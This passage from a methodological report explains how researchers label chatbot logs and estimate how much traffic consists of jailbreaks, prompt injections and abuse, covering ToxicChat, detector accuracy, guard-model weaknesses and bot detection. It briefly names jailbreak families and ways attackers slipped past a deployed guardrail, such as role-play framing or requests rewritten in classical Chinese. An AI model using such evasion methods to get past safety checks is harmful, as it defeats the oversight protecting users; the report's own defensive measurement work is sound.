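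Abuse of a voice assistant may also affect people who overhear it. UNESCO complained in 2019 that voice assistants "model acceptance and tolerance of sexual harassment and verbal abuse", according to the New Statesman (2021). A child who hears a parent harass Alexa and get a playful answer might well learn that harassment is acceptable. The concern applies much less to a text chat that nobody else sees.

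Anthropic let Claude end conversations mainly out of concern for the model's possible welfare. The company is highly uncertain whether Claude has any moral status, but it considers this ability a precaution with little downside. In tests, it found a pattern of apparent distress when users sought harmful content. Such behaviour is weak evidence of suffering, because a model trained to refuse harmful requests might act the same way without feeling anything.

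Critics reply that venting at a machine wrongs nobody. Verona (2026), in *Anthropic Wants You To Stop Being Mean to Their AI Chatbots*, quotes Barry Scannell of the law firm William Fry as saying "you can't be cruel to numbers and maths". Two decades earlier, De Angeli and Carpenter suggested that abuse might be a norm of these conversations, in which the user is master and the chatbot is servant, and so not anti-social behaviour. They still thought it could have moral consequences for individuals and society. De Angeli later asked, in *Ethical implications of verbal disinhibition with conversational agents*, whether such abuse calls for new moral principles or ordinary ones are enough.

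The critics' reply is convincing for a single outburst after a wrong answer, because the outburst is better evidence of a bad chatbot than of a hostile user. It fails for the attack on Tay, because other people had to read what Tay posted. For cases between these two, the answer depends on effects that nobody has measured well. A log study can leave the moral question open by counting abuse of the chatbot separately from jailbreaks and prompt injections, and recording whether the chatbot had just failed at what the user asked.

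## Labelling the conversations

To count jailbreaks, prompt injections and abuse separately, researchers have to label the conversations in a log, or a sample of them. People can carefully read only a few thousand messages, and software that can process a million makes systematic mistakes, so most careful studies combine the two. Researchers write labelling rules, try them on a small set, use a classifier to discard the clearly harmless messages, label the rest by hand, and check a sample of what the classifier discarded.

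Lin, Wang and colleagues (2023) built ToxicChat, a set of 10,166 labelled messages, from a random sample of the opening messages that people sent to an online demonstration of the Vicuna model between March 30 and April 12, 2023.

### Writing the rules and testing them

The rules go into a codebook, which defines each label and gives examples and rulings on borderline cases. For the garden centre's log, the codebook might define direct prompt injection as any typed text meant to cancel the shop's instructions. It might exclude a message like "forget the roses, what about tomatoes?" because the visitor is only changing the subject. The codebook also has to specify how much of the conversation an annotator reads before judging a turn.

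Lin and colleagues took their definition of toxicity from earlier research on offensive language, and marked each message as toxic or not. In a trial, four of the researchers labelled the same 720 messages, and a message counted as toxic if at least three of them marked it that way. The researchers did the labelling themselves instead of hiring people online because the messages might contain personal information.

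In the trial, the researchers found that some users were trying to trick the chatbot into producing toxic content with text that looked harmless. The codebook didn't cover this, so they added a separate jailbreak label. In the finished dataset, about 7.1% of messages are toxic and about 1.8% are jailbreaks. The scheme treats jailbreaks as a special kind of toxic message, so, like Creo and colleagues' definition of a jailbreak, it has no obvious place for a disguised request for malware.

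### Why 96% agreement can mean little

The annotators agreed on 96.11% of the trial messages, but this figure is high partly because only 7.22% of the messages were toxic. An annotator who marked every message as harmless without reading it would still have agreed with a careful colleague about 93% of the time.

Chance-corrected measures of agreement allow for this. The best known, Cohen's kappa, compares two annotators:

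κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the observed agreement, and *p*ₑ is the agreement expected if both people assigned labels at random, each using every label at their usual rate. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

Two annotators who each mark 7.22% of messages as toxic would agree by chance on 86.6% of all messages (0.0722² + 0.9278²). Lin and colleagues don't report a kappa or explain how they combined four people's labels into one figure. If 96.11% is the average agreement between pairs, kappa is about 0.71 ((0.961 − 0.866) / (1 − 0.866)), which is respectable but far from perfect. In a typical pair, each person would have marked 52 messages as toxic. Both would have marked 38 of the same messages, or 58% of the 66 that at least one of them marked.

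Raw agreement can be higher where kappa is lower. Suleymanov, Bayramov and colleagues (2026), in *CourtGuard*, had three people label chatbots' replies to several kinds of attack. All three agreed on 92% of the replies to "Do Anything Now" prompts and on 87% of the replies to DrAttack, a method that breaks a harmful request into parts. Yet kappa, in a version for more than two annotators, was 0.53 for the "Do Anything Now" replies and 0.83 for the DrAttack replies. These figures imply that about 94% of the "Do Anything Now" labels were in one category, so the annotators would have agreed on most of those replies by chance. They also imply that the DrAttack labels were split about evenly.

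### Discarding the harmless messages

Since few messages are toxic, annotators who read everything spend most of their time on harmless ones. Lin and colleagues reduced this work with Perspective, a commercial toxicity detector trained on comments from sites such as Wikipedia. In the trial, no score threshold cleanly separated toxic from harmless messages, but those with very low scores were almost always harmless. The researchers therefore treated any message that scored below about 0.04 as non-toxic without reading it.

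This filter missed one of 48 toxic messages in the trial data. (The 7.22% rate implies 52 toxic messages, and the researchers don't explain the difference.) It removed 4,668 of the 7,599 messages in the first batch, which cut the labelling by about 60%. OpenAI's moderation tool would have cut it by only about 40% at the same tolerance for error.

Two annotators labelled each of the remaining messages. They discussed their disagreements until they agreed, then used GPT-4 to look for toxic messages they had missed. This check could only add toxic messages, because it didn't look for harmless ones wrongly marked as toxic. Settling disagreements by discussion also leaves one label per message and hides which messages people found difficult, so the original labels are worth keeping too.

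The sample is also small. The filter missed one of 48 toxic messages, so allowing for sampling error, it could be missing as many as 11% of them. It may miss a larger share of jailbreaks, which often contain no offensive words. At a rate of 1.8%, the trial set would have contained only about 13 jailbreaks, too few to measure what share the filter misses.

Checking the discarded messages by hand would help to settle this, but Lin and colleagues report no separate check. If annotators read a random 300 of the 4,668 and found nothing toxic, probably fewer than 1% of the discarded messages would be toxic. This uses the rule of thumb that the upper limit is 3 divided by the number checked. The finished dataset would then be missing at most about 47 toxic messages, compared with the more than 700 it contains.

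Companies can audit a filter in live use in a similar way. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (2026) describes a guardrail, or classifier, that the security company Sangfor deployed in March 2026 to screen a chatbot's traffic for harmful content. From April to June, a monitoring system checked the traffic that had passed through the guardrail and found threats that included requests rewritten in classical Chinese, framed as role-play or disguised in mathematical symbols. A trial set collected before April might have contained none of these, so a filter needs new audits as attacks change.

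### How well detectors do on ToxicChat

Once people have labelled a set of messages, researchers can use it to test classifiers. Precision is the share of flagged messages that are truly toxic, and recall is the share of truly toxic messages that the classifier flags. In 2023 OpenAI's moderation tool had a precision of 84.3% and a recall of 11.7% on ToxicChat. About 71 of every 1,000 messages would be toxic. The tool would flag about ten messages, eight of them correctly, and miss the other 63 toxic ones. Researchers who counted the flags without correcting for these errors would report that 1% of messages were toxic instead of 7%.

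Overall accuracy hides such failures, because a program that never flagged anything would still be right about 93% of the time. For this reason, *CHILLGuard* (2026), which presents a guardrail for Chinese, uses the F1 score instead. F1 combines precision and recall as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), and is high only if both are high. OpenAI's tool had an F1 score of 20.6% in 2023.

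| Detector | Precision | Recall | F1 | Jailbreaks flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perspective, 2023 | 90.9% | 2.7% | 5.3% | 1.2% |
| OpenAI's tool, 2023 | 84.3% | 11.7% | 20.6% | 10.5% |
| HateBERT, 2023 | 6.3% | 77.3% | 11.6% | 60.5% |
| RoBERTa trained on ToxicChat, 2023 | 75.9% | 68.7% | 72.1% | 83.5% |
| OpenAI's tool, January 2024 | 54.8% | 69.9% | 61.4% | Not reported |
| ToxicChat-T5-Large, 2024 | 79.8% | 84.8% | 82.2% | Not reported |
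| LR-Guard trained on ToxicChat, 2026 | Not reported | Not reported | 83.7% | Not reported |

The older tools did badly mainly because they were trained on social media and website comments, where people insult each other openly. They could miss a user who politely asked a chatbot to rank races by intelligence, because the request contains no offensive words. HateBERT, which was trained on text from banned Reddit communities, flagged so many harmless messages that it was no more precise than flagging messages at random.

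Lin and colleagues then trained RoBERTa, a small language model, on half of ToxicChat and tested it on the other half. It caught 83.5% of the jailbreaks, compared with 10.5% for OpenAI's tool. This result may overstate how well the model detects new jailbreaks, because the researchers split the messages at random and versions of the same copied jailbreak could have landed in both halves.

OpenAI's tool did much better in January 2024, when its recall was 69.9%, up from 11.7%. The *ToxicChat-T5-Large Model Card* reports the later result, which came from an updated version of the tool and a very low threshold of 0.02. A lower threshold makes a classifier flag more messages, which raises recall and usually lowers precision, so the increase in recall doesn't show how much the underlying model had improved.

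Detectors from 2025 and 2026 have made only modest progress on this test. Islam, Alam and Surdeanu compare their own detector, LR-Guard, with many others in *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (2026). GuardReasoner, a 2025 detector that writes out its reasoning first, scored up to 74.8%, and the 2026 detector LatentGuard up to 81.2%. LR-Guard scored 83.7% when trained on ToxicChat, barely above the 82.2% that ToxicChat-T5-Large achieved in early 2024. When trained on either of two other safety datasets, it scored only about 70%. Training a detector on a few thousand hand-labelled messages from the log being studied may therefore help more than switching to the newest detector.

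Two versions of Llama Prompt Guard 2, which Meta designed to detect jailbreaks and injections, had the lowest scores in the comparison, 32% and 34%. Low scores are unsurprising, since most toxic messages in ToxicChat don't try to trick the chatbot. Islam and colleagues report a single score for all unsafe messages, so their results don't show whether newer detectors are better at finding the jailbreaks.

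### When classifiers disagree

Researchers who can't label a log by hand often run a ready-made classifier over it, and the choice of classifier can change the findings. *WildChat* ran both OpenAI's moderation tool and Detoxify, an openly available toxicity detector, over its whole log.

| Turns flagged | Detoxify | OpenAI's tool | Either | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Users | 8.12% | 6.05% | 10.46% | 3.73% |
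| Chatbots | 3.91% | 5.18% | 6.58% | 2.50% |

The two tools agreed on 93% of all user turns, mostly because neither flagged the harmless ones. Of the turns that at least one tool flagged, both flagged only 36%, and kappa is only about 0.49.

The researchers checked turns that only one tool had flagged and found that most of the flags were correct. The tools therefore disagreed largely because each missed toxic messages that the other caught. Counting a flag from either tool finds more toxic messages, but the researchers don't report checking turns that neither tool flagged.

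The choice of tool also affects how toxic users appear relative to chatbots. According to Detoxify, users were about twice as toxic as the chatbots, while OpenAI's tool showed only a small difference. A study that used only one tool could reach a firm conclusion about users' behaviour that depended mostly on which tool it used.

### Checking classifiers against a model

Providers have the same problem with their own classifiers. In the *Clio* study, Tamkin and colleagues audited the classifiers Anthropic uses to detect harmful conversations. They had Claude 3.5 Sonnet give each conversation in a random sample a "concern score" from 1 to 5. They then grouped similar conversations and compared each group's average score with the share of the group that the classifiers had flagged.

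The correlation was 0.71, so the two methods broadly agreed about which groups were worrying. But a correlation between group averages is weak evidence that they agreed about individual conversations. It also can't show whether the classifiers flag the right number, because the correlation would be the same if they flagged half as many conversations in every group.

The groups where the two methods disagreed were more informative. The classifiers often flagged requests for help with résumés, possibly because résumés are full of personal details and Anthropic forbids using Claude to track people. The classifiers also wrongly flagged programming questions related to security and the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons creatures.

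The classifiers also often missed translations of sexually explicit text. They flagged 60% of the conversations in a group about writing an uncensored novel with extreme sex and violence, and 31% in a group about unconstrained role-play with sensitive themes. These percentages aren't recall rates, because some conversations in each group may have been acceptable. Users didn't necessarily get what they wanted in the missed conversations, since Claude may have refused.

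After finding Claude's scores highly reliable in tests, Tamkin and colleagues treated them as the correct answers when judging the classifiers. The method is cheap and consistent, and it spares people from reading private chats. But it can't reveal mistakes that Claude and the classifiers share. If both label a new kind of jailbreak as an ordinary request, for example, the audit will record agreement.

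Guard models, which are language models trained to classify messages or replies as safe or unsafe, also have known weaknesses. In *Safety Reconstructed*, Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026) revealed a request to several of these models a few words at a time. The verdict depended mostly on the phrase "credit card details", and moving that phrase to another place in the request could reverse the verdict. The models were also overconfident. Qwen3Guard's confidence differed from its accuracy by about 14 percentage points on average, compared with 9 for the researchers' own model.

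Labels also depend on which model assigns them and what instructions it receives. Suleymanov and colleagues gave the same simple instructions to two general-purpose models and tested them on replies that people had labelled. GPT-OSS-20B identified 68% of the harmful replies and the larger Llama-3-70B only 21%, though some of Llama's failures may have come from answers in an unusable format. A specialised version of GPT-OSS-20B that received the annotators' written policy identified 90%.

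A model's judgement is therefore good enough for finding groups of conversations that deserve a closer look, which was Tamkin and colleagues' purpose. It shouldn't serve as the ground truth for an error rate until people have checked it on a random sample from the same log. The sample has to include conversations on which the model and the classifier agree, because checking only their disagreements would miss the mistakes they share.

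### Human labels can be wrong too

Suleymanov and colleagues also used a model to check human labels. In their system, CourtGuard, one language-model agent argues that a chatbot's reply breaks a written safety policy, another defends the reply, and a third decides. When CourtGuard's verdict differed from a label in an existing dataset, three people reviewed the case, and the researchers changed the label only if all three agreed with the verdict. In a sample of 270 ToxicChat conversations, they changed 39 labels (14.44%).

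The 14% figure isn't an error rate for ToxicChat. CourtGuard judges the chatbot's reply, whereas Lin and colleagues labelled the user's message. If a user tries a jailbreak and the chatbot refuses, ToxicChat's record of an attack and CourtGuard's record of a safe reply are both correct. Some of the conversations had no reply, so they were safe by CourtGuard's standard whatever the user had typed. Others were borderline erotica or harassment, on which policies differ. Suleymanov and colleagues acknowledge that many of the changes reflect a different question and aren't evidence of mistakes by the original annotators.

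The audit could also have missed errors, because the reviewers looked mainly at labels that CourtGuard disputed. They knew its reasoning when they decided, which may have swayed them. After the label changes, CourtGuard's best F1 score on the ToxicChat sample rose from 58% to 78%. A rival detector, JailJudge, improved just as much, from 40% to 60%, which suggests that the new labels didn't simply favour CourtGuard. Others gained less, such as LlamaGuard 4, which went from 49% to 57%. These scores aren't comparable with those in the earlier table, because they measure how well a detector judges replies.

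### Hard cases

The audit shows why a codebook should label the attempt and its result separately. A study of attackers needs to count refused jailbreaks, and relabelling them "safe" would remove them from the count. Attempts are also easier to detect in the user's message than in the chatbot's reply. When Lin and colleagues trained a detector on replies alone, it caught 54.4% of jailbreaks, compared with 83.5% for one trained on users' messages. Adding the replies to the users' messages brought no significant improvement.

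Refusals also need careful reading, because a chatbot may begin by declining and then give the forbidden instructions anyway. Suleymanov and colleagues found replies like this among the mislabelled cases in other datasets. CourtGuard can mislabel them too, because to save money it marks any reply containing a standard refusal phrase as safe and skips the debate.

Fiction is difficult to label because a request for a story can be genuine or can disguise a request for harmful content. Suleymanov and colleagues instructed CourtGuard's judge to give no weight to claims that harmful content is fictional. The policy they gave to another detector in the same comparison allows bad actions in a story if they serve the narrative. CourtGuard could therefore label a crime novel unsafe while the other detector labels it safe, even though both follow their instructions. A workable rule might be to label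 a story request as a disguise only if it asks for details that would be useful outside the story, such as a working recipe for a poison. Annotators will still disagree about some stories, so it helps to give fiction its own label, which lets readers include or exclude those conversations.

Quoted attacks cause false alarms in phrase searches, but people can recognise them more easily. If a student pastes a well-known jailbreak and asks why it used to work, annotators can usually tell from the question that the student isn't asking the chatbot to obey it. The codebook still needs a rule for when the chatbot obeys the quoted text by mistake. The user shouldn't count as an attacker, but the turn is worth recording as an accidental injection.

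ToxicChat contains only opening messages, so it can't help with attacks that unfold over several turns. Annotators need to see the conversation up to the turn they are judging, and the codebook should specify whether they may also read ahead. Annotators who read ahead may mistake an innocent chemistry question for the first step of an attack just because they know how the conversation ended. One solution is to label each turn using only the conversation up to that point, then label the whole conversation separately and record the turn at which the attempt became clear. This method will still miss a user who spreads a request over several chats or, as Tamkin and colleagues point out, over several companies' models.

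Most tools and labelled data are weaker outside English. Lin and colleagues removed the few messages in other languages, so more than 99% of ToxicChat is in English. In WildChat, only 53% of turns are in English, with 13% in Chinese and 12% in Russian. A detector that does well on ToxicChat could fail on nearly half of WildChat without anyone noticing. Translating everything into English first is cheap but can lose slang, insults and wordplay. A study that covers several languages needs annotators who speak them and separate precision and recall figures for each language. A study with annotators only for English should limit its findings to English conversations.

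## Estimating what share of traffic is hostile

Once researchers have labelled a log, they can estimate its hostile share, which is the fraction of turns, conversations or users that count as attacks. Published estimates range from about one in ten to one in 50,000, mainly because the studies measured different things.

Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) gives the lowest figure. It examined 250,000 conversations on Claude's consumer website and found that about 0.002% broke the company's rules on elections. The table compares this figure with estimates from research logs and with one from a company's sales chatbot.

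| Study | Service and date | Unit | What counts | Detector | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cercas Curry and colleagues | CarbonBot, 2019 to 2020 | Annotators' ratings of messages | Abuse | People | 6.7% |
| Lin and colleagues | Vicuna demonstration, March to April 2023 | Opening messages | Toxic content | People, after a filter | 7.10% |
| Lin and colleagues | The same | Opening messages | Jailbreaks | People, after a filter | 1.75% |
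| Zheng and colleagues | LMSYS site, April to August 2023 | Conversations | Any flagged message, from user or model | OpenAI's tool | 5.4% |
| Zeng and colleagues | The same, English only | User turns | Mistreatment of the chatbot | Classifier and phrase search, corrected | 0.90% |
| *WildChat* | Free GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 chatbots, April 2023 to April 2024 | User turns | Toxic content | Detoxify or OpenAI's tool | 10.46% |
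| Creo and colleagues | Six pooled datasets, mostly 2023 to 2024 | Conversations | Toxic user messages | Detoxify or OpenAI's tool, depending on the dataset | 5.0% |
| Anthropic | Claude.ai, US consumers, September 2026 | Conversations | Breaches of election rules | Anthropic's analysis tool | About 0.002% |

Only one row measures jailbreaks specifically, and it covers two weeks in 2023. Most of the others measure toxic content, which includes plain requests for forbidden text but excludes politely worded attacks.

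### Why the rates differ

A rate per turn can't be converted into a rate per conversation without checking the log. WildChat has about 2.5 turns per conversation, and 10.46% of its turns are toxic. If no conversation contained more than one toxic turn, about 27% of conversations would contain one. If most of the toxic turns came from a few long sexual role-plays, the share could be well below 10%.

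The estimate also depends heavily on whether sexual content counts as hostile. OpenAI's tool flagged 6.05% of WildChat's user turns, and 88.5% of those were sexual. Without them, the rate falls to about 0.7%. In LMSYS-Chat-1M, 33,968 of the 54,427 flagged conversations contained sexual content, so leaving them out would cut the rate from 5.4% to 2.0%. An operator whose rules forbid erotica has a reason to count these requests even when the user isn't trying to trick the chatbot.

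Studies that use the same detector can also set different thresholds. *WildChat* counted a message as toxic if Detoxify scored it above 0.1, while Creo and colleagues set the threshold at 0.5, so a message scoring 0.3 would count as toxic only in *WildChat*. Creo and colleagues also used OpenAI's labels for the million LMSYS conversations, which make up 45% of their pool, so their 5.0% figure combines results from two detectors. Another 3.5% of the pool comes from hacking events.

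*WildChat* compares several datasets using OpenAI's moderation tool, which flagged 6.05% of user turns in WildChat, 3.08% in a 1,000-example sample of LMSYS-Chat-1M, 0.53% in Open Assistant (whose prompts came from volunteers), and 0.16% in ShareGPT. WildChat and ShareGPT both contain conversations with OpenAI's models, but WildChat's rate is about 38 times as high, probably in part because ShareGPT's users chose which chats to share.

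The rate also varies by model. Among the seven models on the LMSYS site for which Zheng and colleagues give figures, the share of conversations with a flagged user message ranged from 2.3% for GPT-3.5 to 22.8% for Vicuna-33B, with Llama-2-13B-chat at 2.8%. Vicuna-33B had only 5% of these models' conversations but 26% of the flagged ones. Without it, the combined rate would fall from 4.4% to 3.4%. An operator that switched to a less protected model might therefore see more forbidden requests, as people learned that such requests worked.

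But better-protected models don't always get fewer attempts. GPT-4's rate was 5.0%, more than twice GPT-3.5's, although the two resisted the same 50 jailbreaks equally well. GPT-4 may have attracted more people who wanted to test it.

Safeguards more directly affect any rate that includes the chatbot's replies, such as the LMSYS figure of 5.4%. In WildChat, the chatbots' replies were toxic more often than the users' messages in April and May 2023, until OpenAI updated its models in June. A rate based on both sides of the conversation would have fallen that summer even if users had behaved as before.

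When a study defines misuse by a company's own policy, the definition can change from one day to the next. Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) describes rules that took effect on November 12. They gather the restrictions on fake accounts and deceptive campaigns, some of which had been in the section on elections, into a new section. A conversation about running fake accounts for a candidate might therefore have counted as an election violation in September and as deceptive activity in December. The update also added rules on abusing the models, which could raise the total number of violations even if users typed the same things as before.

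### Correcting for a classifier's mistakes

A classifier's flag rate is rarely the true rate, but researchers can correct it if they know the classifier's precision and recall. The messages it flags correctly make up the flagged share multiplied by precision. They also make up the true share multiplied by recall. Setting the two equal gives:

true share = flagged share × precision ÷ recall

OpenAI's 2023 tool had a precision of 84.3% and a recall of 11.7% on ToxicChat. At those rates, the true share is about 7.2 times the flagged share, so a flag rate of 1% implies a true rate of about 7%. Lin and colleagues found the same rate by hand, which is expected because the precision and recall come from the same dataset.

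The same correction would raise WildChat's 6.05% to 44%, which is hard to believe. The tool's recall also seems to have been much higher on WildChat. Detoxify flagged 8.12% of user turns there, and OpenAI's tool also flagged 46% of those, far more than one would expect if it found only 12% of toxic messages. Much of the toxic text in WildChat is sexual, and explicit wording is probably easier to recognise than the polite or disguised requests that the tool missed in ToxicChat.

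The overlap between the two tools offers another way to estimate WildChat's true rate. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking one catch and seeing how many marked fish turn up in the next. Here, the flags from Detoxify are the marks and those from OpenAI's tool are the second catch:

8.12% × 6.05% ÷ 3.73% ≈ 13%

This assumes that every flag is correct and that the tools miss hostile messages independently of each other. Both tools probably miss many of the same disguised messages, which pushes the 13% estimate down, while false alarms push it up. 13% is still more plausible than 44%.

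The correction changes when the tool is updated. The January 2024 version of OpenAI's tool, run at a low threshold, had 54.8% precision and 69.9% recall on ToxicChat. The true share would be about 0.8 times the flagged share, so a flag rate of 1% would imply about 0.8% instead of 7%. Readers can't make the correction if a study names the tool but not its version and threshold.

Precision is especially unlikely to carry over to a service with fewer attacks. If ToxicChat's figures hold for all its messages, OpenAI's 2023 tool wrongly flags about 1.7 of every 1,000 harmless ones. That matters little when 71 of every 1,000 messages are toxic. But if only one message in 1,000 is toxic, as might be true of a bank's chatbot, most of the flags will be false alarms:

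| | ToxicChat | Bank's chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic messages per 100,000 | 7,100 | 100 |
| Correct flags | 831 | 12 |
| False alarms | 155 | 166 |
| Precision | 84% | 7% |
| Estimate using ToxicChat's precision and recall | 7.1% | 1.3% |

The estimate for the bank would be 13 times too high. A formula that uses the false-alarm rate, the share of harmless messages that the tool flags, avoids this particular error:

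true share = (flagged share − false-alarm rate) ÷ (recall − false-alarm rate)

For the bank, it gives the correct answer of 0.1%. But the flagged share (0.178%) is so close to the false-alarm rate (0.167%) that a small error in either greatly changes the result. If the false-alarm rate were really 0.15%, the estimate would more than double. Both formulas also assume that the tool has the same recall on both services, which could easily be false if the bank's customers write in a different style.

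ToxicChat's own figures are also somewhat uncertain. Lin and colleagues measured precision and recall only on the messages that people had labelled, which excludes those that the Perspective filter had discarded as harmless. Precision would be lower if the tool wrongly flagged any of the discarded messages, and recall would be lower if it missed any toxic ones among them.

ToxicChat's correction is therefore reasonable for a similar anonymous demonstration, with English opening messages, the same definition, the same version of the classifier and a similar rate of toxicity. It shouldn't be used for a company's chatbot, for a different language or for whole conversations. If a conversation had five toxic messages and the classifier's chances of flagging each were independent, a recall of 11.7% per message would become 46% per conversation. The correction also can't be used to count jailbreaks,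 because some jailbreaks aren't toxic and most toxic messages aren't jailbreaks.

The safest solution is to measure the classifier's errors on the log itself. Reading a random sample of flagged messages gives its precision, the share of flagged messages that are attacks, and reading a random sample of the rest shows what it missed. If attacks are fairly common, researchers can skip the classifier and read a random sample of the whole log. If they read 2,000 messages and find 20 attacks, or 1%, the 95% confidence interval (a range calculated so that it would contain the true value in 95% of such samples) is about 0.6% to 1.5%, which is precise enough for many purposes.

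### When the sample contains only a handful of cases

Measuring very rare attacks requires much larger samples. Anthropic's 0.002% of 250,000 conversations is about five conversations. A count of five is consistent with an expected count anywhere from 1.6 to 11.7, so the 95% interval for the rate runs from about 0.0006% to 0.005%, with the top about seven times the bottom. Narrowing the uncertainty to about 20% either way would take around 100 cases, or five million conversations at the same rate.

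The sample may have contained fewer than five breaches. EconoTimes' *Claude Will Add State-Based Voting Answers and Official Results* (2026) reports that another figure in the same analysis, the 0.01% of conversations that asked for voting recommendations, was the upper end of a 95% interval. If the 0.002% is also an upper end, which is unconfirmed, it probably represents only one conversation. In that case, breaches were unlikely to be more common than one in 50,000, and the figure shouldn't be read as a best estimate.

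A rate this low is also sensitive to classification errors. If Anthropic's tool wrongly labelled one harmless conversation in 50,000 as a breach, false alarms alone would produce five cases. If it missed half of the real breaches, the true rate would be twice the measured rate. The confidence interval accounts for sampling error but not for either kind of classification error.

The hostile share also depends on which conversations are in the denominator. According to EconoTimes, the 250,000 conversations were a random sample of US consumers' chats on Claude.ai from September 21 to 27. Only 0.51% of them, or about 1,275, were about elections or voting. Five breaches would be 0.4% of those, about 200 times the headline rate of 0.002% for the whole sample.

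The estimate also depends on which week is sampled. Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026) reports that on Election Day, more than 5% of US conversations were about elections or voting, about ten times the September share. If the same fraction of these conversations had broken the rules as in September, the overall rate would have risen from 0.002% to about 0.02%, even though people asking about elections would have been no more likely to misuse Claude. Anthropic said misuse remained rare, which is consistent with either rate.

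Finally, the interval assumes the conversations are independent. If one person had all five hostile conversations, perhaps while trying to produce a batch of fake campaign posts, the sample would contain only one hostile user, and another week might easily contain none.

### Scripts, templates and duplicates

A script can inflate the hostile share of traffic by submitting thousands of jailbreaks, or make attacks look rarer than they are among human users by submitting thousands of translation jobs.

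Luo, Shen and Wu, in *LPDetective* (2025), describe a way to find such scripts by looking for templates. A script that writes descriptions of 500 garden products, for example, might send 500 messages that differ only in the product's name. LPDetective works in four steps:

1. It groups messages by the sender's "fingerprint", a set of technical features that helps to identify the user.
2. Within each group, it counts the single-character changes between every pair of messages, as Shen and colleagues did for jailbreak prompts, and divides the count by the length of the longer message.
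3. It gathers the most similar messages into clusters.
4. It extracts the wording that the messages in each cluster share, leaves gaps for the parts that vary, and uses the resulting pattern to recognise later messages.

The researchers tested LPDetective on 118,000 messages sent to Microsoft's Bing Copilot on one day in March 2024. Bing's existing detection rules, which use signals such as mouse movements and the reputation of IP addresses, attributed 33,294 of them (28.2%) to bots. LPDetective had a precision of 94.6% and a recall of 93.4%, but these figures mostly measure its agreement with Bing's rules, which may miss some bots.

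Engineers labelled the messages in two other collections by hand, with three people judging each one. They attributed to bots 15.8% of 15,783 selected WildChat interactions and 14.0% of 28,412 conversations from ChatLog, another collection of ChatGPT conversations. LPDetective did about as well on these as on Copilot. Its patterns come from past logs, so it can be slow to recognise a new kind of script. Its developers also designed it mainly for English.

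The templates that Luo and colleagues found these bots using on Copilot were mostly for ordinary jobs. The most common, with 1,319 messages, asked for example sentences and their translation into Chinese, and another was for planning advertising campaigns for Amazon sellers. Some involved pornography or gambling. Luo and colleagues present the bots as a security threat because an attacker could use one to exhaust a chatbot's computing capacity. An operator might reasonably regard all the bot traffic as abuse of a free service, but counting it with jailbreaks and insults would put Copilot's hostile share at 28% or more, and most of that would be translation, rewriting and similar work.

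Researchers who leave bots out of the count of hostile messages also have to leave them out of the total. Suppose 28.2% of messages come from harmless bots and 1% of the messages from people are hostile. The hostile share of the whole log is then 0.72%. If the operator blocked the bots, the share would rise to 1% even though the number of attacks stayed the same.

Automatically removing duplicates can discard messages from real people, who also repeat themselves. Someone who pasted the Narotica jailbreak into WildChat 18 times would be hard for LPDetective to distinguish from a script, and discarding those messages as bot traffic would remove one of the log's most persistent jailbreakers. Keeping one copy of each prompt per IP address is a better compromise. For WildChat's seven most prominent jailbreak prompts, this would reduce 9,845 uses to 1,297, a fall of 87%. A study should give both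 totals, since the first shows how much work the attacks create for the service and the second is closer to the number of people involved.

Finding duplicates is harder without connection data. When Luo and colleagues skipped grouping by fingerprint, LPDetective's F1 score on Copilot fell from 94.0% to 85.5%. Zheng and colleagues noticed batches of near-identical messages in LMSYS-Chat-1M, but outsiders can't tell whether one person sent them because the public version contains no user identifiers.

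### Counting users as well as messages

Counting hostile messages and counting hostile users can give very different impressions of the same log. Suppose the garden centre's chatbot receives 5,000 messages from 1,000 visitors. Nine visitors each send one message trying to override its instructions, and a tenth visitor sends 200. The hostile share is 4.2% of messages but only 1% of visitors. Without the tenth visitor, it would be 0.2% of messages and 0.9% of visitors. The share of messages helps in deciding how much traffic a filter must handle, but the share of visitors is a better guide to how common the behaviour is.

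In WildChat, between 531 and 1,297 of the 204,736 IP addresses (0.26% to 0.63%) sent at least one of the seven prompts. The upper figure adds up the addresses for each prompt, so it counts an address more than once if it sent several of them. The lower figure is the number of addresses that sent "Do Anything Now", one of the seven.

This share covers only users of these seven prompts and leaves out those who wrote their own jailbreak or copied a less popular one. The share of users who tried any jailbreak must therefore be at least as high and could be several times higher, but *WildChat* doesn't estimate it. IP addresses also don't correspond exactly to people, though the resulting errors affect both the number of jailbreakers and the total number of users, so they may partly cancel out in the ratio.

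The 9,845 uses make up about 0.4% of WildChat's user turns, slightly lower than the share of users who may have sent the prompts. This is partly because a jailbreak usually takes only one turn. Once the chatbot has adopted a persona, the user can continue with ordinary-looking requests that contain no jailbreak. If every use began a new conversation, the prompts would appear in 0.9% of conversations, more than twice their share of turns.

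The share of users who have ever attacked a chatbot also rises with the length of the study, because each person has more chances to attack. WildChat averages about five conversations per IP address, whereas a panel that follows people for a year may include hundreds per person. A higher share of attackers in the panel wouldn't show that its members were more hostile. Researchers could compare the two by counting how many users attack within their first five conversations, or by reporting the share per month of use.

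### What is known about ordinary commercial traffic

Providers publish more figures than they used to, but few of them are rates. Anthropic (2026) reports on its transparency page that it banned 11.4 million accounts between January and June 2026. An earlier edition of the page (Anthropic, 2026) gives 1.45 million for the previous six months. Bans rose almost eightfold, but the share of users who are hostile may not have, because Claude may have gained users and Anthropic may have become better at detecting violations. Resellers' replacement accounts also add to the count.

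The bans cover breaches of the company's terms and its rules on supported regions as well as attacks, so the 11.4 million could include someone in an unsupported country who used Claude only for homework. We also can't convert the total into a share of users without the number of active accounts over the same period.

Appeals give a rough idea of how many bans were mistakes. Users filed 398,000 appeals in the first half of 2026, and Anthropic overturned 42,000 bans, which is 10.6% of appeals and 0.4% of bans. The error rate is probably between the two, because wrongly banned users are more likely to appeal than users who knew they had broken the rules, but some wrongly banned users don't appeal.

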